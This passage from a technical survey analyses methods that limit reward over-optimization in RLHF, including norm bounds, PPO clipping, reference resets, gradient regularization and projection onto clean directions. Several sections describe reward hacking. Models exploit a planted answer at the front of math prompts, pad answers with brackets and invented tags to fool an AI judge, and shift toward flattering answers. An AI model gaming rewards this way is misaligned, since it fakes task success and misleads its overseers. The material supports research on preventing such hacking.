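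Wi and Park justify the limit with a theorem about forgetting. Let Δ be the update written as one long vector, and let F be the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect the model's predictions. Under a standard approximation, the update lowers the log-probability of the weights given the pretraining data by ½ΔᵀFΔ. This drop is at least ½λ_min·Σσ_n², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of F and the σ_n are the update's singular values.

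The published theorem has λ_min·√(Σσ_n²) instead, which is wrong for small updates. If F is the identity and the update has norm 1, the loss is 0.5, but the theorem says it is at least 1. Even the corrected inequality shows only that large updates must do damage. Showing that small updates are safe requires an upper bound on the loss, ½λ_max·Σσ_n², and the largest eigenvalue λ_max may be enormous.

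Wi and Park fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to recognize paraphrases or to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They then retested it on its pretraining task using text from books, where it had scored 61.6% before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning task | Method | Spectral norm of update | New task | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | LoRA | 3.39 | 89.1% | 3.8% |
| Paraphrases | SCLoRA | 0.94 | 90.3% | 32.0% |
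| Sentiment | LoRA | 12.12 | 94.8% | 32.4% |
| Sentiment | SCLoRA | 0.45 | 95.4% | 51.3% |

SCLoRA forgot less than LoRA on both tasks without learning less. A version with the same three factors and penalty but no clipping scored 17.6% on the pretraining task after paraphrase training and 49.7% after sentiment training. Clipping therefore contributed about half of this advantage in the first case and less than a tenth in the second.

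The table also shows that the norm predicts forgetting poorly across tasks. LoRA's sentiment update was almost 13 times as large as SCLoRA's paraphrase update, yet the two models retained nearly the same accuracy.

The shape of the update may explain some of the difference. Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation*, trained separate LoRA adapters for several tasks and merged them into one vision-language model. Replacing each adapter's singular values with their average before merging preserved more of what the adapters had learned. They conclude that updates concentrated in a few directions interfere more with other knowledge. But the experiment does not fully separate shape from size, because averaging also makes an update smaller by some measures. For example, singular values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 become four values of 1, which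 keeps the nuclear norm at 4 but halves the Frobenius norm.

### Weight penalties and averaging in preference training

These experiments used correct labels or solutions, so there was no flawed reward to exploit. The main comparison of distance penalties in preference training comes from an older paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, in which Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA to be helpful and harmless. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and then trained on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily got worse, while commonsense question answering improved and then declined.

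Lin and colleagues tried several remedies at a range of strengths: early stopping, LoRA, penalties on the absolute or squared distance from the starting weights, and a penalty on changes in the model's outputs. They also tried averaging the weights before and after preference training:

W = (1 − α)·W0 + α·W_trained = W0 + αΔ.

Here W0 is the instruction-tuned model from which preference training began. Averaging therefore shrinks the finished update by a factor α without changing its direction.

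Every remedy reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others, including both distance penalties. In separate PPO runs, it also beat KL penalties of three strengths. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports a further improvement from merging during training instead of afterwards.

The comparison is limited evidence about over-optimization for two reasons. The reward in the main plots comes from Lin and colleagues' own reward model, so a method that gave up only undeserved reward would look worse than one that kept it. The restricted models also trained on the best answers from an earlier, unrestricted run rather than on their own, so the penalties could not influence which exploits that run found.

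Only a smaller test used an independent judge. Lin and colleagues shrank the updates of two public 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, using different values of α for the lower, middle and upper layers. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3% for one model and from 11.3% to 11.5% for the other, and scores for reading, common sense and translation also rose slightly. Differences this small could be noise, so the safest conclusion is that shrinking the updates did no harm. The average α was 0.2, which by the formula keeps only a fifth of the update. Keeping so little without harm would be striking, but the paper may use α for the share removed in this test.

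The effect of averaging also depended on which layers were averaged. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the lowest third of OpenLLaMA's layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They suggest that the lower layers represent basic features of language that every task needs. This is another reason to set a separate distance limit for each layer.

### Shrinking an over-optimized update

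The closest thing to a test of over-optimization comes from image generation. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion with LoRA to maximize scores from a model of human preferences. After long training, the images scored high but looked visibly worse, and in a run on a small set of prompts the model collapsed to producing nearly identical images.

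To measure over-optimization, Clark and colleagues trained on one preference model, HPSv2, and evaluated the images with another, PickScore. They compared three remedies: early stopping, a penalty for changing the model's predictions, and multiplying the finished LoRA update by a constant below 1. Shrinking the update worked best. It also needs only one training run, whereas the penalty needs a new run for each strength.

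An advantage over early stopping suggests that the method reduces over-optimization rather than just delaying it. But PickScore is a weak substitute for true reward. Both preference models started from the same image-and-text network and learned from human choices between generated images, so they probably share flaws that a policy could exploit to score well on both.

Whether shrinking the update beats early stopping can depend on what the model learns first. Suppose the true reward is 2a − 1.5b², where a is the size of a genuine improvement and b is the size of an exploit. Training ends at a = b = 1, where the true reward is 0.5. Shrinking both to two thirds raises it to 0.67. If the model learned the exploit first, no earlier checkpoint would have exceeded 0.5, so shrinking does better. If it learned the improvement first, stopping before it learned the exploit would have given a reward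 of 2. Clark and colleagues' result suggests that their model learned its unwanted behavior early or throughout training, but it does not establish whether language models do the same.

### Why distance in weights is a poor guide to exploitation

No published study appears to have varied a bound on the update's norm and measured true reward under a flawed proxy. The evidence for norm bounds is about forgetting and stable training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, which penalizes the size of the gradient during training. This steers the model towards flat regions, where small weight changes have little effect on the objective. The paper reports that the reward model is more accurate in these regions. The method raised win rates judged by GPT and stopped a policy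 from exploiting an AI judge on mathematics problems. These results show that regularizing training can reduce reward hacking, but they don't show whether a norm bound would, because the method does not limit the distance from W0.

A bound on the norm of the weight update may not control how much the policy's answers change. For small updates, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F now measures how strongly each weight change affects those answers. Suppose F has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 0.001 in another. An update of length 0.1 then produces a divergence of 5 nats in the first direction and 0.000005 nats in the second. A norm bound allows both equally because they have the same length. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that some large weight changes caused no forgetting, while some small ones did.

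*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* draws the same distinction for prompts. A limit on how many words an optimizer may edit does not limit how much the model's behaviour changes. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no better at identifying defects.

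A bound tight enough to block simple exploits may also block useful training. In the earlier example of a reward that favours length, a rank-1 update of norm 0.016 doubled answer length. SCLoRA's updates, which Wi and Park chose to prevent forgetting, had spectral norms of 0.45 and 0.94. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different layers and models, but a limit in that range would allow updates much larger than the one that doubled answer length.

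A norm bound does not guarantee the protection of early stopping, because training can continue inside the ball. In the earlier two-weight example, the true-reward gradient is (1, 0) and the proxy gradient is (1, 2). If the policy has not yet sampled the exploit, training first makes only the genuine improvement and reaches the edge of the ball at (δ, 0). Once the policy samples the exploit, training raises the proxy further by moving along the edge to δ(1, 2)/√5. The distance from W0 stays at δ, but the true reward falls from δ to 0.45δ.

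A fair test of a norm bound would have to continue training well after the update reaches its limit. It should compare the bound with earlier checkpoints of an unbounded run and with scaled-down copies of that run's final update. Both take less work than a new parametrization, so the bound is worth the extra work only if it beats them.

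## Trust regions and moving reference models

A norm bound does not distinguish between two weight updates of equal length, even if one changes the policy's answers far more than the other. Trust-region methods instead limit the change in the answers. They usually measure this change from a recent version of the policy rather than from the initial model, so the centre of the permitted region moves during training.

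### A guarantee for the proxy reward

Let μ be the policy that generated the latest batch of answers and π a candidate for the next policy. Training has to predict from μ's answers how much reward π would earn. The usual prediction is the *surrogate objective*,

L(π) = J(μ) + E_μ( Σ_t (π(y_t|s_t)/μ(y_t|s_t)) · A_t ).

J(μ) is the average reward of μ, y_t is the token at position t, and s_t is its context (the prompt and all earlier tokens). A_t is the token's advantage, the amount by which choosing it changes the expected reward. The prediction is accurate for small changes, but it weights each context by how often μ reaches it, so it does not account for how different early tokens lead to different later contexts.

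Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a limit on this error. Their setting discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, and in the notation above they prove that

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C · D_max, where C = 4aγ/(1 − γ)².

D_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context, and a is the largest possible advantage. When π = μ, the divergence is zero and the right-hand side equals J(μ), so any policy that raises the right-hand side above J(μ) has a higher reward than μ. Repeating this step produces a sequence of policies whose reward never falls.

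With γ = 0.99 and a = 1, C is about 39,600, which allows only tiny steps. The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore drops the penalty and maximizes L(π) while keeping the average KL divergence from μ below a fixed limit. The average is easier to measure than the maximum, but limiting it constrains the policy less. A divergence of one nat in a context that arises once in 10,000 times adds only 0.0001 nats to the average. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to TRPO, which only approximates the penalized method.

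Even the exact guarantee covers only the reward used in training, because J is the average of that reward. Suppose a policy gives a correct one-token answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. The proxy reward is 1 for the correct answer and 2 for the flattering one, while their true rewards are 1 and 0. Each update moves five percentage points of probability to the flattering answer. The surrogate is exact for one-token answers, so the guarantee holds and each update raises the average proxy reward by 0.05. After ten updates, the average proxy reward has risen from 1.1 to 1.6, while the average true reward has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4.

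No update in this example exceeds 0.011 nats by TRPO's measure, yet the ten together cover 0.55 nats.

### Clipping the probability ratio

TRPO needs expensive second-order calculations. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its KL limit with a simple rule for each sampled token. With r_t for the ratio π(y_t|s_t)/μ(y_t|s_t), PPO maximizes the average of

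min( r_t · A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ),

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest edge and ε is often 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its ratio above 1.2 brings no further gain. If the advantage is negative, the same is true below 0.8. A token that μ chose half the time can thus rise to 60% or fall to 40% before PPO stops rewarding the change. The minimum leaves the gradient in place when a token has moved the wrong way, so training can still correct it.

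Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio outside the permitted range, but updates driven by other tokens can still move it outside. The range also moves, because the new policy replaces μ after each iteration and the ratio resets to 1. A token's probability can therefore start at 1%, grow by a factor of 1.2 per iteration, and reach 95% after 25 iterations without the ratio leaving the range. TRPO recentres its trust region in the same way, so neither algorithm limits total drift.

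The original argument for clipping was that it stabilizes training. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, clipping averaged 0.82. The best KL penalties averaged 0.72 to 0.74, and training without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39. The training reward was also the measure of success in these tasks, so the experiments could not detect over-optimization.

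### What clipping misses in language models

Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much the distribution changes. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, but moves only 1% of the probability. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, but the ratio of 0.81 is inside the range. The total variation between two next-token distributions is half the average of |r_t − 1| over tokens sampled from μ. PPO in effect estimates that average from the one token it sampled.

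Their alternative, DPPO, blocks updates that move the policy outwards when the measured divergence exceeds a limit. The simplest version measures only the change in the sampled token's probability. To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. DPPO came close, while methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, even at very low learning rates.

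They traced the collapse to updates that lowered the probability of a token in a failed answer by more than 50 percentage points, for example from 0.9 to 0.3. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, and blocking them alone stabilized training. This resembles DPO, where lowering the probability of rejected answers also causes most of the damage.

The choice of centre for the trust region also mattered. The software that generates answers and the software that computes gradients assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, even with identical weights. When Qi and colleagues centred the region on the probabilities recomputed by the gradient software, instead of those used to generate the answers, the mismatch grew and training collapsed.

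Better control of each step does not by itself reduce reward hacking. In two experiments with a learned reward model, DPPO raised the proxy reward faster than GRPO and to a higher final level, but faster over-optimization would produce the same pattern. The resulting 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2, so it had clearly not collapsed into exploiting the reward model. But a single final score does not show when true reward peaked, or how far the model had moved from its starting point by then.

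The theoretical guarantee is even weaker for long answers. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate the classical error bound for an answer of 4,096 tokens whose next-token distributions each change by at most 0.0001 nats. The bound allows the surrogate to be wrong by up to 1,677, when the largest possible reward is 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with extra assumptions, which is still more than the whole range of the reward.

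They also point out that clipping leaves some very large gradients untouched. If the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900, and PPO does not clip it when the advantage is negative. (The paper prints these two probabilities the wrong way round.) To prevent this, they discard an entire answer if any of its tokens exceeds the divergence limit.

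Later work refines the measure. *BandPO* (2026) converts a divergence limit into a clipping range that depends on the token's probability. For instance, if no probability may change by more than 0.05, the ratio may rise to 51 for a token with probability 0.001 but may fall only to 0.94 for one with probability 0.9. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions DPPO's use of one limit for every position in an answer. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) criticizes DPPO and its relatives for still using the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update points outwards.

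Clipping therefore limits the sampled ratios, but this limit only loosely matches a trust region over the policy's distributions. A closer match would make each step safer, but it would not keep a long training run near its starting point.

### Moving the reference model on purpose

A KL penalty against the SFT model limits total drift, but some developers move that reference model during training, which removes the limit. The table compares where each method centres its trust region.

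| Method | Centre | When the centre moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed KL penalty | SFT model | Never |
| TRPO and PPO | Policy that generated the latest answers | Every iteration |
| Hard update or reset | Earlier copy of the policy | After a set number of steps, or when progress stalls |
| Soft update | Running average of recent policies | Every step |

The hard and soft updates come from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. Their method, TR-DPO, keeps the DPO loss but replaces its reference model. A hard update copies the current policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update instead averages the weights of the two models after every step,

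reference ← α · policy + (1 − α) · reference.

Moving the reference model changes the size of DPO's gradients. Each preference pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. A hard update copies the policy into the reference, so every margin returns to zero and every weight to 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this helps because the loss surface flattens as margins grow. If the chosen answers have started to become less likely by then, training can hardly reverse the trend until a reset restores the curvature.

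The usual soft update barely restrains the policy. With α = 0.6, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by an average of two thirds of a step, so margins stay close to zero and DPO keeps updating on every pair at nearly full strength throughout the run.

The reported results suggest that this reduces over-optimization, although it would be expected to worsen it. In a toy problem, DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the training data, while both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability of such sequences. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue preferences at several values of β. GPT-4 rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At small KL divergences from the SFT model, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. At larger divergences, DPO's ratings declined, while TR-DPO's stayed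 higher and reached a higher peak.

Direct comparisons were less uniform. TR-DPO beat DPO more often than it lost in eight of 12 combinations of model size, task and update type, but the soft version lost on both tasks at 6.9 billion parameters. With Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.7% for the hard version and 18.2% for DPO. The DPO figure comes from another group's paper, whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues copied, so small differences in training could account for part of the gap.

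Reference resets apply the hard update to reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours. They were concerned that as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty can grow until it dominates the loss and the policy stops improving. Whenever validation scores fell or levelled off, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer's state.

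Continuing the first stage without a reset led to a sharp drop in scores on competitive programming, while resetting let the model keep improving. By the end, accuracy had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding. These gains cannot be credited to the resets alone, because Liu and colleagues also changed the data, the reward and the number of sampled answers between stages. Even with resets, the model began to repeat its answers without stopping in the third stage, which they remedied by penalizing answers that did not end properly.

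### Flat regions and accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues explain resets differently, connecting them directly to reward hacking. They argue that many exploits sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, an AI judge might give a wrong answer a high score because of one odd arrangement of brackets, but a low score if the arrangement changed slightly. Training that avoids sharp peaks should therefore avoid such exploits.

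The argument has three steps. First, as described earlier, penalizing the gradient's norm steers training towards flat regions. Second, if small changes in the weights barely affect the reward, then the small changes they cause in the answers barely affect it either. Third, similar answers should have similar true rewards, so a large gap between their proxy scores must be an error.

The last step comes with a formula. Call two answers close if they differ by at most δ, and suppose that the true rewards of close answers differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two answers sampled from the policy are close and yet have proxy scores more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ. Then the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's answers exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

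2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

If Lδ = 0.2, K = 3 and one pair in ten is of this kind, the excess loss is at least 0.03. This lower bound decreases as such pairs become rarer.

The second step relies on strong assumptions. The proof treats an answer as a point in continuous space, drawn from a normal distribution with fixed spread and an average that the weights control. It also requires the slope of the proxy reward to change smoothly. But language models choose discrete tokens and have no standard measure of distance between answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in the model's internal representations, but acknowledge that in mathematics a tiny change can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

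A reward model can also be wrong in a flat region. Suppose it adds 0.1 for every extra sentence. Neighbouring answers get similar scores, so the formula detects no error, yet ten sentences of padding add a full point. Ackermann and colleagues did not encounter flat but incorrect regions in their experiments, but they warn that if a proxy has them, gradient regularization could cause reward hacking, and a falling gradient norm would be misleading. A small gradient can also mean that the policy has collapsed to a single answer, since the policy gradient vanishes in that case too.

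### Resets and gradient penalties against a KL penalty

To test the link, Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a large reward model supplying the gold score. They reset the reference every 200 steps. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient norm spiked. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell. Random changes to the weights then reduced the proxy reward by less, and the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current answers also fell. The next stage therefore began in a region where the proxy was more accurate. On this account, resets indirectly regularize the gradient, because ordinary gradient descent drifts towards flatter regions if it continues long enough after the reward stalls.

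The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | SFT only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed KL penalty | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

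Resets improved GRPO by 8 to 16 points in three of the four models and made no difference in the fourth. They had almost no effect on DPO, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues reported large gains. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that DPO, which has no separate reward model, has no sharp peaks of this kind to avoid.

Explicit gradient regularization needs no resets. It computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, recomputes the gradient, and uses the difference to steer away from steep regions. In Ackermann and colleagues' MATH runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers. In a test on open-ended instructions, GPT-4.1-nano both provided the preferences for the reward model and judged the final results. The researchers tuned the strength of each method and stopped each run early according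 to its win rate.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization came first at every model size, though by less than two points in the smaller models. Its advantage depended on the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline three times, which produced reward models of different accuracy. With the most accurate one, resets won 42.4% of comparisons, gradient regularization 40.2% and the KL penalty 38.5%. With the other two, gradient regularization led, winning 28.3% and 29.2% to the KL penalty's 25.1% and 27.6%. Win rates therefore depended far more on the reward model than on the regularizer.

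The differences were largest where the proxy was easiest to exploit. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on school mathematics using scores from an AI judge of the same size. It solved 37.5% of test problems before training and 1.9% after training without regularization. With a KL penalty it reached 55.5%, and with gradient regularization 67.8%. In a similar run with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the unregularized model learned to raise its score by adding superfluous brackets and invented tags, and its gradient norm rose as this hacking began. When a rule-based check replaced the judge, the larger policy solved between 72.4% and 75.7% of problems under all three training methods. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either regularizer in these mathematics experiments, so a better KL setting might narrow the gap.

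### Further from the start, with less exploitation

Reference resets and gradient regularization both often reached a higher true reward than a fixed penalty did, even though each reset lets the policy move away again without penalty and gradient regularization ran without any KL penalty. This suggests that distance from the starting model does not itself cause exploitation, since resets should then make it worse.

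The mathematics of resets deepens the puzzle. The ideal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If every stage reaches its ideal policy and then becomes the next reference, the exponents add up, and after k stages

π_k ∝ π_ref · exp(k·r/β).

This is exactly the ideal policy for a single stage with the weaker penalty β/k. In the earlier example, a fixed penalty with β = 1 would hold the flattering answer at 23%. With resets, its ideal share would be 69% after three stages and 94% after five.

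Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker penalty does equally well in practice. They compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed penalty at β = 0.06, which should have the same ideal policy after five stages. After those stages, the two Pythia 1B policies had similar proxy rewards, but the one trained with resets had a much higher gold score. At equal KL divergence, it also beat the policies trained with every fixed penalty they tried. Lowering the penalty in stages, without moving the reference, closed only part of the gap.

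The two procedures share an ideal policy, so the advantage must come from the path training takes to reach it. In the two-weight example, too, the direction of the update, rather than its size, determined how much of the gain was genuine. Flatness may be what improves the direction. Another possible explanation, which Ackermann and colleagues also mention, is that the strong penalty within each stage keeps the policy near the good region that the previous stage found.

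In the summarization experiment, resets in GRPO count as a reduction under the delay-or-reduction test because they gave a higher gold score at equal divergence and at equal proxy reward. It is doubtful that this reduction would last through long training. As stages accumulate, the ideal policy approaches one that gives only the answers with the highest proxy reward, so continued resets should eventually bring back any errors in the proxy. The reset-interval experiments lasted 1,500 steps, too few to rule this out.

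In Gorbatovski and colleagues' own ratings, TR-DPO scores higher than DPO at equal divergence. However, each of their points is a separate run with a different β rather than a checkpoint from one long run, and later summarization results show no consistent gain. Gradient regularization has the best evidence for a higher peak, because it outperformed methods that had been stopped early, before their worst declines. It would not have had that advantage if it only moved more slowly along the same curve.

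## Projecting updates onto directions learned from clean data

Reference resets and gradient regularization affect the direction of training only indirectly. A developer who has some training data without loopholes can choose the direction explicitly by finding which way the weights move when trained on that data, then allowing only those movements in later training. Deng and colleagues tried this in May 2026 on a small language model, using mathematics problems with a planted loophole.

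The loophole comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), in which the correct answer appears at the front of each prompt, where it looks like a problem number. For example, a question about how many carrots a horse can earn on a chessboard begins with "0.", and the answer is 0. The trained model calculated a net gain of 2 carrots and then answered 0. A checker that reads only the final answer rewards this, but the model fails when the number is missing or wrong.

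Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting model grew similarly with and without the loophole. KL divergence was therefore not useful for detecting hacking in these runs, which is a good reason to look at the direction of the weight updates instead.

### How hacking changes the direction of the update

Deng and colleagues compared a clean run of Qwen2.5-3B with a run that learned to exploit the loophole. For each weight matrix, they found the leading output direction of the update since the start of training, which is the pattern across the layer's outputs that the update changes most. They measured the cosine of the angle between this direction at step 20 and at step 80.

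In the clean run, the average cosine was about 0.8 (37 degrees) in nearly every type of matrix. In the hacking run, it was about 0.6 (53 degrees). In that run's worst layers, the cosine sometimes fell below 0.1, so the two directions were almost perpendicular. Comparing the five leading directions together gave slightly lower values in both runs and a similar gap between the runs.

This drift fits the idea that hacking moves the weights in a new direction, but it could also reflect the size of the later changes, because the update at step 80 includes everything learned by step 20. Suppose training moves an output pattern by 1 unit in the first 20 steps and then moves it at a right angle. The cosine is 0.8 if the second movement is 0.75 units long and 0.6 if it is 1.33 units long, even though the turn is 90 degrees in both cases.

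The measurement also compares each run with its own earlier state, so it does not show that the hacking run left the directions that clean training uses. Projecting updates onto those directions works only if the hacking run leaves them.

### Keeping only the clean directions

The method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), starts with a short supervised run on clean data. For each matrix, it takes the K leading output directions u_1, …, u_K of the resulting update and their singular values σ_1, …, σ_K. During reinforcement learning, it then replaces every gradient G with

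G′ = UΛUᵀG, where U = [u_1, …, u_K], Λ = diag(α_1, …, α_K) and α_i = σ_i/(σ_1 + … + σ_K).

Each row of G corresponds to one of the layer's outputs. UᵀG picks out the part of the gradient that lies along the clean directions, Λ gives more weight to the stronger directions, and U returns the result to the original matrix size. With K = 1, this is an ordinary projection. With K = 2 and singular values of 3 and 1, the method keeps three quarters of the gradient along the first direction and one quarter along the second.

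In the earlier example of a two-output layer, the proxy gradient is diag(1, 2), and its second diagonal entry is the exploit. If clean training changes only the first output, then u_1 = (1, 0) and the projection leaves diag(1, 0), which is the genuine improvement. But the method restricts only which outputs an update can change, not which inputs trigger the change. If the exploit instead makes the first output respond to the number at the front of the prompt, the gradient has rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), and the projection removes nothing.

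With plain gradient descent, TDGA is equivalent to LoRA with one of its two matrices frozen, where the update is written as UΛ^(1/2)A and only A is trained. Deng and colleagues did not run rank-K LoRA, which is a natural control because it has the same rank limit but learns its output directions from the proxy reward.

Adam would change the method further, because it divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's recent size. With K = 1, this replaces the pattern u_1 with its signs. For example, the pattern (0.98, 0.2) becomes (1, 1), which points 33 degrees away. In a large layer whose pattern has normally distributed entries, the angle is about 37 degrees. The update would still have rank 1, but it would not follow the direction learned from clean data. Projecting the step after Adam computes it would avoid this. Deng and colleagues do not name their optimizer, so it is unclear whether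 the problem affected their runs.

### Results after two epochs

All methods used 24,379 training problems and 1,498 held-out problems. The table gives the true reward, the average score on problems without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training data. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimization, is another method that favours flat regions.

| Method | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Peak |
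|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.190 | 0.00 | 0.505 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.509 |
| SAM | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.525 |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.541 |

After two epochs, the projected runs had a much higher true reward than ordinary training, but ordinary training had reached 0.505 before it collapsed. Stopping it exactly at its peak would have given at least 95% of the true reward that any projected run had after two epochs. Early stopping can therefore provide most of the same benefit if it is timed well.

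Peak scores were 0.017 to 0.036 higher with projection, but this is weak evidence that projection raises the peak. With one sampled answer to each of 1,498 problems, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013. The projected runs also stayed near their peak for longer, which tends to raise the maximum of a noisy curve. SAM reached a higher peak than rank-1 projection and still collapsed, so a gain of this size is not specific to projection. The table reports no repeated runs.

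The two-epoch figures also come from a point in training that favors the method. Each of 8 GPUs processed 4 items at a time and accumulated 64 such batches before an update, so each step used 2,048 items. If the items are completions, at 8 per problem, each step covers 256 problems and two epochs take about 190 steps. If the items are problems, two epochs take about 24 steps. The first reading fits better, because ordinary training took about 50 steps to reach a proxy reward near 0.9, and under the second reading its true reward would have been zero by step 24.

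Deng and colleagues report that the rank-5 and rank-10 runs stayed unhacked until about step 200, so their two-epoch scores were probably taken just before hacking began. Those scores show that projection had preserved true reward up to that point, but not that the protection lasts. Only the rank-1 run avoided the high-proxy regime for all 400 steps, or about four epochs.

Projection at ranks 5 and 10 clearly delays hacking, which starts roughly four times later than in ordinary training. Rank 1 either prevents this exploit or delays it beyond the end of the experiment. Deng and colleagues do not plot true reward against KL divergence, so it is unknown whether the projected policies were better at the same distance from the starting model or had simply moved less far from it. The evidence supports their abstract's claim that the method "delays shortcut exploitation".

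In this environment, a long delay before a model exploits the planted answer is weak evidence that exploitation has been prevented. Wang, Joshi and colleagues made the planted answer harder to use by replacing it with a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. A 7-billion-parameter model then took longer to exploit it, and longer still when the calculation had more steps, but every run eventually reached a reward close to 1.

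### Slower training as an alternative explanation

Projection can slow training regardless of which directions it keeps. In a layer with 2,048 outputs, projecting a random gradient onto one random direction leaves on average 1/2,048 of its squared length, or about 2% of its length. Unless the optimizer rescales the projected gradient, the steps become tiny. Deng and colleagues don't report a run with a random subspace of the same rank, which would show how much of the delay comes from the clean directions, or one with a lower learning rate, which would show how much comes from slower training.

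The learning rate was 0.00001, ten times the rate that Wang, Joshi and colleagues used for the same kind of problem. Hacking was also fast in the original experiments, so the higher rate did not cause it, but it may have made the collapse worse. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same loophole, and it kept a true accuracy of 5.7%. Their test was stricter, since an answer counted only if it stayed correct when the planted number was wrong.

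Training on clean prompts reached 48.4% on that stricter test. The scores of 0.51 to 0.54 under projection are therefore about what training on clean prompts can achieve, although the two tests are not directly comparable. The table omits the scores of the untrained model and of the clean run that Deng and colleagues used to measure drift. Without the untrained model's score, we can't tell how much the projected policies learned. The rank-1 score hardly changed between the first and second epochs, as it would if the policy had almost stopped changing.

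### The cost of clean data

The method's supervised run needs clean problems with worked solutions. A developer who has these could instead hold some back as a test of when to stop ordinary training or, with enough of them, train on them directly and avoid the loophole. Projection is most useful when the clean set is large enough to reveal good directions but too small for full training. Deng and colleagues describe the supervised run as short but do not say how many steps or examples it used.

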